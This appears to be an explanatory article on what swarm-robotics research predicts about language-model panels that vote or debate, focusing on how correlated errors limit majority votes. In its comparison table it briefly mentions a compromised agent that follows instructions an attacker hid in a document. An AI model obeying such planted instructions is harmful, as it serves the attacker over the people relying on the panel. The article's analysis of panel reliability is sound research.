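# What robot swarm research predicts about groups of language models that vote or debate

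## How robot swarms and panels of language models reach a decision

In swarm robotics, large groups of simple robots coordinate without a leader. Each robot senses a small part of its surroundings and exchanges short messages with nearby robots. Much of the research is about how the robots can agree on one option, such as one of several building sites or one of two paths, when no single robot has enough information to choose reliably.

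Researchers who work with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a similar problem. A model that answers a hard question once may well be wrong, so they combine several answers, from repeated runs of one model or from different models. Sometimes they let the models read one another's reasoning first. Swarm engineers have already used mathematical models and robot experiments to describe how groups of unreliable members come to agree, and how often they agree on the right option. Whether those results apply to language models depends on how similar the two kinds of group are.

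### Twenty robots on a black and white floor

Swarm engineers call the general task the best-of-n problem. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* defines it as a swarm of N robots choosing the best of n options. Each option has a quality, which the robots try to measure, and a cost, the average time a robot needs to take one measurement. The swarm has made a collective decision once at least (1 − δ)N robots favour the same option, where the designer sets the tolerance δ well below one half. With 20 robots and δ = 0.1, at least 18 must agree. This state is usually called consensus, whether the agreement is unanimous or covers only a large stated majority, and a swarm can reach it on the wrong option.

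In *Collective Perception of Environmental Features in a Robot Swarm* (2016), Valentini, Brambilla and colleagues placed 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots 7 cm across, in a walled arena two metres square. The floor was a grid of 400 black or white cells, and the robots had to find out which colour covered more of it. The colours can stand for almost anything a robot might survey. In *BayesCPF* (2025), black tiles represent bleached coral colonies.

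Each robot stores an "opinion", either black or white. Ten robots start with black and ten with white. Each robot then alternates between exploring and advertising. To explore, it wanders at random for about ten seconds and measures the share of that time it spent over floor of the colour that matches its current opinion. One exploration covers little of the floor. *Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception* (Kaiser, Potten and Hamann, 2023) simulates a version of the task in which the sensor takes a reading every 0.2 seconds and the robot moves at most 10 cm per second, so one exploration yields about fifty readings along at most a metre of floor, or roughly ten of the 400 cells.

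The robot then broadcasts its opinion to robots within about 70 cm, for a time that averages ten seconds multiplied by the share it has just measured. On a floor that is 66% black, a robot with the opinion "black" will typically measure about 0.66 and broadcast for 6.6 seconds, while a robot with the opinion "white" will broadcast for 3.4. Black is therefore broadcast for about twice as long as white when the robots are evenly split. On a floor that is 52% black, the times are 5.2 and 4.8 seconds, and the noise in a ten-second walk is easily larger than the difference. When its broadcasting time runs out, the robot applies an update rule to the opinions it has heard, such as copying a random neighbour or joining the majority, and goes back to exploring with the resulting opinion.

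In this cycle, a robot never changes its opinion because of its own readings. If it holds "white" and spends ten seconds on black cells, it stays white but advertises that opinion for a very short time. Its neighbours have to correct it. Engineers borrowed the mechanism from honeybees. A scout bee that has found a good nest site dances for longer and so recruits more of the other scouts, as March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023) describe in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*.

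Nothing in the arena collects the robots' readings or counts their opinions, and no robot has a tally for the whole group. Valentini (2019), in *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?*, treats this absence of a central authority as a foundation of the field, because it lets a swarm grow or lose members without failing. He also explains that robots keep exploring even when their opinion has not changed because repeated measurement reduces the effect of noise. The approach worked reasonably well on the 66% floor, where Valentini and Brambilla's robots settled on black in all or nearly all of their 15 runs, depending on the update rule.

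Why should twenty poor observers do better than one? The reason is statistical, and Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, measured it on the same kind of floor in simulation. Their robots each formed an opinion from their own readings and then took majority decisions. With one colour on 52% of a finely mixed floor, a single robot picked the right colour 60% of the time. If robots err independently, some of their mistakes point one way and some the other, and a majority is right more often than its members. Condorcet's jury theorem gives the exact figure. For an odd number n of voters, each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

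P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. For 29 robots with p = 0.60 this comes to about 87%. The simulated swarms followed the theorem closely at every size up to 29, and they did so whether the robots pooled all their votes at once or only compared opinions with neighbours until everyone agreed.

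The gain depends heavily on what the individuals can see. When the same amount of colour lay in two solid halves instead of a fine mix, a robot tended to see only one half, and its accuracy fell to 52%. By the theorem, 29 such robots would reach only about 58%. Adding robots can also lower accuracy. When Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues gave their simulated robots bodies that got in one another's way, accuracy peaked at somewhere between 10 and 15 robots and then fell, because a robot turning to avoid a neighbour takes no new readings.

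### Vote, ensemble and debate

With language models, an agent is one running copy of a model, and a panel is a group of agents that answer the same question. Two copies of one model can give different answers because the software normally picks each next word at random, using probabilities the model computes. A different early word can lead to different reasoning and a different conclusion.

In a vote, each agent answers without seeing the others' answers, and the most common answer wins. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) applied this to reasoning problems by sampling many worked solutions from one model and counting only the final answers. The method assumes that faulty reasoning leads to many different wrong answers, while sound reasoning, however varied, tends to lead to the same right one. When that holds, the right answer can win with well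 under half the votes.

An ensemble is a panel whose members are different models. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026), for example, combines three models with different architectures. If at least two give the same label, the system chooses it. If all three differ, the system averages their probabilities and chooses the label with the highest average. Two of the models, Llama-3-8B and ModernBERT, disagreed on 14.2% of the test examples. An ensemble needs such disagreement because a second model that always gives the same answer as the first adds nothing.

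*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "debate". In debate for oversight, a judge hears competing arguments about an answer it may be unable to check on its own. In debate for answer generation, models revise their own responses after reading other models' responses. The comparison with swarms concerns answer generation.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that most later work has varied. Each agent first answers the question alone. An ordinary program then pastes the other agents' answers and working into a new prompt for each agent and asks for an updated response. A round ends when every agent has responded, and the program can run further rounds with the new answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formalises a version in which all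 agents update in parallel from the previous round's responses, so no agent sees another's revision until the following round. At the end, the program takes a vote over the last answers. The two methods are easy to compare because a plain vote is a debate with zero rounds.

Du and colleagues illustrate the process with a problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent muddled the algebra and guessed 225 gems. The other found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After they exchanged solutions, the second agent kept its answer. The first accepted the 140 rubies but repeated part of its mistake about the emeralds and arrived at 560. Both gave 595 after another exchange. Neither agent had proposed 560 at the start, so a debate can produce new options as it goes, whereas robots on the floor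 have the same two options throughout.

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) finds that debates commonly end when the agents take a majority vote, a judge model decides, or no agent objects any longer. Nearly all systems also stop after a fixed number of rounds, in case the agents never agree.

### Where the two kinds of group match

The parts line up as follows.

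| Robot swarm | Panel of language models | Role in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Agent | Holds one current answer and can replace it |
| Noisy sensor reading | Sampled answer | Carries some information, with random error |
| Shared patch of floor | Shared training data or source document | Misleads several members in the same direction |
| Advertising time | Persuasiveness | Affects how far an answer spreads |
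| Stubborn robot | Compromised agent | Repeats one answer whatever it receives |

Some of these matches are closer than others. A sensor has a fairly stable error rate, and *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors* (2022) assigns each robot one probability of reading black correctly and another for white. A language model has no single error rate, because its chance of error changes from question to question. The match between a shared floor and shared training data looks closer. *RAL2M* (2026) attributes the dependence between models' judgements to the large overlap in the internet text they learned from. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes full independence as unattainable, though it reports that committees of different models kept the correlation between their errors low enough for voting to help. A compromised agent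 might be one that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. It resembles a stubborn robot only as long as it keeps to one answer and does not adapt its arguments to the other agents.

The parallel between advertising time and persuasiveness is the weakest. Robots are programmed to set their advertising time from a measurement of the floor, so they advertise better options for longer. An argument's persuasiveness has no such built-in link to its quality, and a wrong solution that is well worded may spread further than a correct one that is not. Stated confidence is a poor substitute for measurement. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that debate systems rarely ask agents how sure they are, and that language models tend to express high confidence even when they are wrong.

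Panels of language models are small, often with three to ten members. Tillmann's review includes several studies in which three or four agents did best, and recent work has stayed near that range. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) tests three agents, and *HCP-MAD* (2026) got its best results with five voting agents on one benchmark and seven on a harder one. There are exceptions, including a system with more than a thousand agents. Robot experiments are fairly small too, with 20 e-pucks, for example, or up to 35 of the coin-sized Kilobots that March-Pons and colleagues used. But the equations for swarms often track only averages, which assumes a group so large that chance fluctuations cancel out, whereas one unlucky sample in a panel of five is a fifth of the vote.

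Robot swarms and language model panels differ more in how they communicate. A Kilobot message holds at most nine bytes and reaches robots within 7 cm. The robots that Kaiser and colleagues simulated store the opinions of no more than four neighbours. In a standard debate, every agent reads every other agent's full answer, including the reasons for it, and can refer back to earlier rounds. The reasons let an agent check a claim instead of counting how many others make it, but they also make the answers longer. Tillmann cites a derivation in which the text that a final judge must read grows with the square of the number of agents, so text can crowd a panel much as robots crowd a swarm.

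Perhaps the most consequential difference is that robots return to the floor in every cycle and take new readings along a new path. In the basic form of debate, agents return to the same question with the same training, and the only new information is what the other agents wrote. Agents that can run code or search for documents are more like the robots in this respect.

### Nine agents and a software change

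Because of these differences, a result about robots cannot be treated as a result about language models, but it can be the basis for a prediction. A prediction here has three parts: a property proved or measured in swarms, a premise that language models meet the conditions behind that property, and a consequence that an experiment could confirm or refute.

Suppose a software team wants to know whether a proposed change to its program is safe to release. Nine agents read the change and answer "safe" or "unsafe". Each is right 70% of the time, for safe and unsafe changes alike, a figure assumed for the arithmetic. The team could take a vote among nine samples of one model, build an ensemble of nine different models, or let the agents debate. Nine votes between two answers cannot tie.

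The jury theorem, which described the simulated robots well, applies to agents that err independently of one another. If the nine agents do so and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.7^5 × 0.3^4, or about 17%. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine brings the total to 90%, so a simple majority vote should cut the error rate from 30% to about 10%.

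If a real panel with these members scored only 75%, the theorem would still be true, but its premise would be in doubt. There is already reason to doubt it, because all nine agents read the same code and the same description by the programmer who wrote it. If that description wrongly calls the change a harmless tidying-up, it could push all of them towards "safe" at once.

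## Why correlated errors limit a vote

The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same probability p of being right, with p greater than one half. Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and with enough voters it is almost certain to be right.

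If each of the nine software reviewers is independently right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 90.1% of the time. With three reviewers the figure would be 78.4%, and with twenty-five about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) likens the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. As the number of votes grows, the share that are correct settles close to 70%, and the majority is right whenever that share is above half.

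According to the encyclopedia entry, agents who answer separately are not necessarily independent. Voters who never speak to one another still share evidence, concepts and methods, and whatever misleads one of them will probably mislead others.

### How many independent votes nine agents are worth

The usual measure of this dependence is the pairwise correlation r between two agents' correctness. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. When every pair of agents has the same r, the share of correct votes in a panel of N has the variance

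p(1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

Independent votes have no r term, and their variance is simply p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent votes that would fluctuate as much as the N correlated ones:

effective number of votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies this formula from survey statistics to teams of language models. At r = 0.1, nine agents are equivalent to five independent votes. At r = 0.3, nine agents are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and a hundred agents to only 3.3. As N grows, the effective number of votes approaches but never exceeds 1/r.

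The ceiling suggests that correlation merely wastes votes, so that a large panel does no harm beyond its cost. That is too optimistic.

### When a larger panel does worse

Suppose the software team gets two kinds of questions. Each agent is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of the questions and with probability 0.4 on the other 40%, so its average accuracy is still 70%. On any single question the agents err independently, so the jury formula applies to each kind separately.

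| Agents voting | Right on the 0.9 questions | Right on the 0.4 questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 70.6% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 66.2% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Three agents are slightly more accurate than one, but adding more lowers accuracy. On the easier questions, where a single agent is already right nine times in ten, nearly all the improvement comes from the first few votes. On the other questions, each additional vote makes a wrong majority more likely, and accuracy keeps falling long after it has stopped rising on the easier ones. A very large panel is right only on questions where the correct answer is the one an agent is most likely to give.

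The effective number of votes misses this completely. When the agents are repeated samples of one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič show that r depends only on how much the chance of being right varies between questions:

r = variance of that chance across questions / (p̄(1 − p̄)),

where p̄ is the average accuracy. Here the variance is 0.06 and r is 0.06/0.21, or about 0.29. Nine agents are therefore worth 2.7 votes, up from 1.9 for three agents. The effective number has risen while the accuracy has dropped. Three truly independent votes at 70% would score 78%, and no panel in the table gets near that.

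Another panel can have the same average accuracy and the same correlation but behave quite differently. Suppose each agent is right 78.6% of the time on 89.1% of the questions, and never right on the other 10.9%. The average is again 70% and r is again 0.29, but nine of these agents voting together score about 87%, and a very large panel reaches 89%. The panels differ in how many questions the agents get right less than half the time. The correlation r doesn't capture this difference because it measures how much the share of correct votes varies across questions, while the result of a large vote depends on whether that share settles above or below one half on each question.

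Correlation limits how much voting can change accuracy. For questions with two answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that a very large panel's accuracy differs from a single agent's by at most 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − r). This bound is 30 percentage points in both examples; the first panel loses 10 points and the second gains 19. When r is close to 1, the bound is close to zero, so voting can neither help nor hurt much.

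Condorcet's result still holds if voters are independent once all their shared circumstances are known, and if each voter is right more than half the time in all of those circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these conditions are hard to meet together. Independence is plausible only when the list of circumstances covers everything the voters share, but a list that long will almost certainly include some misleading circumstances, in which most voters are wrong.

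A weaker condition is enough for larger groups to remain better. Competence must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. For example, questions with a competence of 0.55 must be at least as common as questions with a competence of 0.45. When questions at 0.6 and 0.4 are equally common, the gains and losses from adding voters cancel exactly, so any extra questions at 0.6 produce a net gain. The panel in the table fails this condition because it has many questions at 0.4 and none at 0.6.

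### When there are many wrong answers

With more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed on questions where a single agent usually fails. Suppose an agent answers an arithmetic problem correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A large panel of such agents will almost always choose the correct answer. But if the agents are still correct 40% of the time and give the same wrong answer 45% of the time, the panel will almost always choose that wrong answer.

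In their proof, Fortuna and Bertalanič compare the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Let d be the correct answer's probability minus the wrong answer's. If d is positive, the chance that the wrong answer ties or beats the correct one in a vote of N agents is at most exp(−Nd²/2), which shrinks exponentially with N. If d is negative for even one wrong answer, the correct answer's chance of winning falls towards zero by the same argument. A large vote therefore returns the model's most common answer, and its accuracy is the share of questions on which that answer is correct.

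They tested this with 13 open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 agents, on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. They used the 30-agent teams' answers to estimate how often each model gave each answer to each question, then calculated the expected accuracy of a vote for any team size. Across 650 combinations of model, question set and team size, the calculated and observed accuracies differed by an average of 0.48 percentage points. Because the estimates came from the 30-agent teams, part of the match at that size is automatic, but the smaller teams are a fair test.

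Increasing a team from 2 agents to 30 raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. Often at least one agent gave the correct answer, but the vote didn't select it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a vote of 30 agents did no better than a single agent, which was right 34.3% of the time, even though at least one of the 30 was right on 54.4% of the problems.

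These numbers come from an unfavourable setting, because the prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning and most of the models complied. Two models reasoned first, and voting helped them more. Going from one agent to 30 raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Their correlation was also lower, at 0.66 compared with 0.81 for the others.

Lowering the correlation is not enough to make a vote more accurate. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made Qwen2.5-7B's answers more varied and less correlated. Its voting accuracy did not change, because the extra variety was in wrong answers.

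Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. If a model's estimates for a question centre on a value that is off by b and scatter around it with variance s², the expected squared error of an average of N estimates is b² + s²/N. Adding estimates shrinks only the second term. On rough estimation problems, with errors measured in powers of ten, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that b² made up about 87% of the squared error for a typical model, so averaging any number of estimates could remove only about 13%. One problem asked how long a line all the people of Australia would form if they joined hands. Four of five agents multiplied population by arm span but reported about a tenth of the product, so the average of those four answers is also about ten times too small.

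### Difficulty, misleading cues and copying

Correlated errors can have at least three causes, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

Some questions are hard for every agent. If the nine agents must judge a change that depends on subtle timing between two processes, all of them may be close to guessing. Their errors will be concentrated on such changes, which raises r. When each agent is right half the time, the vote is also right half the time, however many agents there are, so voting neither improves accuracy nor reduces it.

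A misleading cue does more damage because it favours a particular wrong answer. The programmer's misleading description is one example, and a false belief that several models picked up from the same web pages would be another. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that courts and many expert panels normally rely on shared evidence. The jury theorem assumes that only the truth links the votes, but in practice the shared evidence links them too. Adding jurors can therefore settle what the evidence suggests but can't correct for evidence that points the wrong way.

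Copying, which is possible in a debate but not in a plain vote, differs from both because one agent's error causes another's. Suppose each member of a large panel is right 70% of the time when judging alone. One member answers first, and each of the others either copies that answer, with probability c, or judges alone. When the first answer is wrong, the share of correct votes among the others is 0.7(1 − c), which falls below one half once c exceeds about 29%. Above that level, a large panel is right exactly when its first member is, which is 70% of the time.

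The votes alone may not show why a model makes errors. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the code could be hard or the model could be relying on a bad description, and the tallies would look the same.

### Why small groups can be best

Biologists arrived at much the same mathematics by studying animals. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) models a group of animals using two cues to choose between two options, such as two patches of food. Each animal samples the first cue independently, and its sample is right with probability R. The second cue is the same for every animal, like a landmark the whole group can see, and is right with probability S. Each animal votes by its own cue with probability q and by the shared cue otherwise, and the majority decides.

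Larger groups are reliably better only if q is greater than 1/(2R). Otherwise, a very large group is right with probability S, the same as the shared cue alone. With R = 0.55, more than 90% of the animals must rely on their own cue to meet this condition. If only 75% do, about 41% of the group votes correctly based on their own cues and 34% votes incorrectly. The remaining 25% all follow the shared cue, and they always decide the outcome because their votes outweigh that 7-point difference.

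The table of software reviews is an instance of this model. Suppose the programmer's description is right for 60% of changes, and each agent relies on it half the time and otherwise on its own reading of the code, which is right 80% of the time. An agent is then right with probability 0.9 when the description is accurate and 0.4 when it is not. For a large panel to correct a wrong description, q, the probability that an agent relies on its own reading, must exceed 0.625. Here q is 0.5, so a very large panel is right for only about 60% of changes, the same as the description.

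Small groups avoid some of this by chance. Among three agents, two will fairly often have read the code for themselves and got it right, and they can then outvote a misled third. With 25 agents, the share who do so is much less likely to rise far enough above its average to form a majority, so the panel of 25 is right on only 15% of the misleading questions, compared with 35% for the trio. However, when the shared cue is no better than a coin toss, Kao and Couzin find that a group of the best size is far more accurate than a huge group but only slightly more accurate than one animal.

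They also calculated that larger groups are reliably better in 31% of cases if all values of R, S and q are equally likely. This rises to 50% if the animals always use the more reliable cue. A second model has a single cue, such as a smell in water, that currents make clearer or more confusing for everyone at once. Larger groups are reliably better in a third of those cases, and the best group size is usually either one or infinite. In a model with both complications, larger groups are reliably better in 7.6% of cases. These percentages are shares of a range of possible parameters, which real environments may not fill evenly.

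Evidence from live animals is more limited. Santos, Przybyzin and colleagues (2016, *Collective Decision-Making in Homing Pigeons*) released flocks of different sizes and found that larger flocks were no more accurate at choosing the direction home. Shared cues would explain this, but the result does not show that they were the reason.

*Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* examines one possible remedy, which is to split the group into subgroups. The split discards some information, so the group acts like a smaller one, which can help when a shared cue is strong. With the numbers in the table, nine agents score 70.6% in a single vote and 71.2% if they vote in three trios and the trios then vote. A single trio would still score higher, with a third as many agents.

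### Robots on striped floors

For robots, a shared cue can be a patch of floor, like the solid halves that lowered accuracy in Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues' simulations. On a floor with wide stripes, all the cells that a robot crosses in one exploration may have the same colour, so it learns little more than it would from one cell. Its neighbours are probably on the same stripe and will find the same colour. *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots* (2024) cites several studies in which such spatial correlation made collective decisions less accurate. It measures clustering with the Moran index, which is near 0 for a randomly coloured floor and approaches 1 as cells of the same colour become more clustered.

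In *Decision-Making Algorithms*, Bartashevich (2021) built nine floor patterns that arranged the same amounts of black and white differently. Her simulations showed that clustering the colours could significantly worsen the swarm's decisions, so a floor's difficulty depends only partly on the margin between the colours.

Bartashevich and Mostaghim (2021), in *Multi-featured collective perception with Evidence Theory*, then looked for remedies that did not require controlling where the robots drive. They simulated 20 robots on a floor of 400 cells, at first with three colours, and ran each of seven patterns 100 times. Each robot stored a degree of belief between 0 and 1 in every colour, rather than just an opinion, and could also assign belief to "one of these two colours". The main question was how a robot should merge its beliefs with a neighbour's conflicting ones, and the simulations compared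 eight formulas for this.

The choice of formula mattered most on stripes. Under Dempster's rule, the classical formula, the average belief in the correct colour stalled at about 0.5. Plain averaging left the robots uncertain on every pattern. The best formula on stripes, PCR5/6, brought the median of the average belief to 0.917 after 400 simulated seconds. When two robots from different stripes meet, each certain of its own colour, PCR5/6 leaves both with equal belief in the two colours. Each then picks a colour at random to investigate next. Bartashevich and Mostaghim suspect the formula works because conflict sends the robots back to explore, which takes longer but covers more of the floor.

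On randomly coloured floors, every formula tested did significantly better with 60 robots than with 20. But on striped floors, PCR5/6 did significantly worse with 60, and far fewer robots became certain of the correct colour in the time allowed.

They also compared robots that shared their accumulated beliefs, which already included what they had heard from others, with robots that shared only their latest measurement of the floor. Sharing raw measurements generally produced fewer runs that ended far from the correct answer, probably because the same evidence did not circulate repeatedly. However, on stripes with one clearly dominant colour, PCR5/6 did better with accumulated beliefs.

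The best formula also performed poorly when there were many options. After 2,000 seconds on stripes with five colours, about 62% of the robots were fully certain of the correct one. With ten colours the whole swarm failed, and on stripes with larger numbers of colours the robots tended to settle on the second most common colour.

PCR5/6 helped because the floor still held evidence that the robots had not seen, and disagreement led them to look for it. A panel that samples one model repeatedly has no new evidence to find, but an agent that runs the program's tests does, because the test results do not depend on what the programmer wrote in the description.

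### What a larger panel should do

The prediction for language models assumes that agents that answer separately give independent answers once the question and everything they share are fixed. Under that assumption, adding agents will reduce random error but not shared error. On questions where the shared error is the most likely answer, a larger panel will be wrong more consistently than a single agent.

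An experimenter could test this by sorting questions by whether a model's most common answer is correct. As the panel grows, voting accuracy should rise on the questions where it is correct and fall on the rest. The prediction would be wrong if large panels regularly chose the correct answer on questions where most single samples give the same wrong answer.

Adding voters makes the software team's results worse when a change has a misleading description. One agent is wrong about such changes 60% of the time, a vote of nine is wrong 73% of the time, and a vote of twenty-five is wrong 85% of the time. With twenty-five agents, the typical count is 15 to 10 for the wrong answer. When the description is accurate, the count is usually 22 or 23 to 2 or 3 for the right answer, so a narrow margin is a useful warning here. That warning would disappear if the description were persuasive enough to mislead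 nearly every agent.

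## How far language models make the same mistakes

A panel of models corrects a mistake only when enough of its members avoid it. Researchers have compared the errors of hundreds of language models on exam questions, points of law and true-or-false claims. In nearly every comparison, models err together more often than chance would explain. The apparent size of the effect depends on the measure, and the simplest measure can rank pairs of models in the wrong order.

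### Measuring shared error

Suppose two pairs of models each answer 100 questions.

| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, each model 90% accurate | 81 | 18 | 1 | 82% |
| Pair B, each model 60% accurate | 50 | 20 | 30 | 80% |

The models in pair A are right or wrong together slightly more often than those in pair B. Pair A's models agree this often because accurate models are usually both right, and their figures are exactly what two independent models with the same accuracy would produce. The models in pair B are both wrong on 30 questions, while two independent models with their accuracy would both be wrong on only 16.

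Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that removes this effect:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. It is 82% for pair A, which has an error consistency of 0, and 52% for pair B, which has an error consistency of 0.58. When the two models in a pair are equally accurate, as they are here, error consistency equals the correlation r.

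Error consistency still counts two different wrong answers as agreement, although in a vote they would go to different options. Goel and colleagues propose a measure called CAPA, which uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options to compute how often two models would pick the same one, then corrects for accuracy as error consistency does. A simpler measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on the questions both get wrong. With four options, models choosing randomly among the wrong answers would match one third of the time.

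That baseline assumes that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead use the rate at which other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. This isolates what two particular models have in common, but it also subtracts the effect of wrong options that all models tend to choose, which can make a vote pick the wrong answer.

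Pairwise measures do not determine how a larger panel behaves. Two of the software team's hypothetical panels had the same average accuracy and the same pairwise r, but a vote of nine members scored 70.6% in one and about 87% in the other.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore measures β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any method that selects one of the models' answers is right on at most 1 − β of the questions. A panel with a lower β can still have a worse vote. All nine agents fail together on about 0.4% of questions in the first of those panels and on about 11% in the second, which has the better vote.

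All these measures of error need an answer key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a check that does not. For example, two models judge, in separate prompts, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Across tests, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, after a correction for their tendency to answer yes. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The software team could use it by asking separately whether a change is safe and whether it is unsafe.

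### Accurate models err more alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, compared with 13% for random choice. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice.

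They then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. On HELM, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when the models had the same developer, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face questions, accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared developer (7) or a shared base architecture (8). In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and again the more accurate models had more similar errors.

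Models from different companies can still make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

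Better models can still share fewer errors in total, even if they agree more often when both are wrong. Two weak models that are both wrong on 25 of 100 questions, and give the same answer on half of those, share about 12 wrong answers. Two strong models that are both wrong on 6, and give the same answer on 80% of those, share about 5. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) reports a change to a voting system that removed 85% of the wrong votes but concentrated the rest on fewer answers. Improvements can make shared errors rarer but the remaining ones harder for a panel to outvote.

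### What shared errors cost a panel

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each and no internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but the paper does not report how often this would happen by chance.

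In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the 15 models averaged about 75%. Their combined vote scored almost ten points higher and beat 11 of the 15 individually, so it was a good choice for a user who did not know which model was best. The vote fell short of the best model partly because the models shared errors, but also because the 14 weaker models each had an equal vote. The paper's conclusion that voting does not help because the models fail together is therefore too strong.

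The 98.4% figure also does not show that the panel collectively knew the law, because fifteen random guessers would give at least one correct answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

The benchmark also groups models by how often they choose the same option, and the strongest models cluster together regardless of developer. Because this grouping uses raw agreement, highly accurate models would cluster even if they were independent, as pair A does. The corrected measures from Kim and Goel and their colleagues are better evidence that more accurate models make more similar errors.

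*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent language models' errors are. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label most often chosen by 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%. In a simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns scored about 94%.

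All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and about one in eleven of those answers was wrong.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most annotators read differently, but ambiguity can't explain all of them. When Kohli repeated the test on pairs of chatbot responses with a fixed correct choice, the nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes, and the panel scored 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5%. People share errors too, though less. On the three sets of sentence tasks, ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

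Simple adjustments did not help. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature all left the effective number near 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points.

### Questions that defeat every model

Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A perfect choice among the models' answers would therefore have scored 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. On 63 difficult programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same five. These counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate of shared failure in mathematics runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some shared failures may reflect faulty questions. One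 of the ten hardest items in the Colombian benchmark had an answer option that gave two different percentages.

Whether every model gets a question wrong depends heavily on the question's format. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then removed the options from 79 of these questions and had five language models grade the written answers. Every model tested failed on the same 10. When there are options, at least one model in a large pool will nearly always guess correctly. This is also how, for 98.4% of the questions in a law exam, at least one of 15 models can be right.

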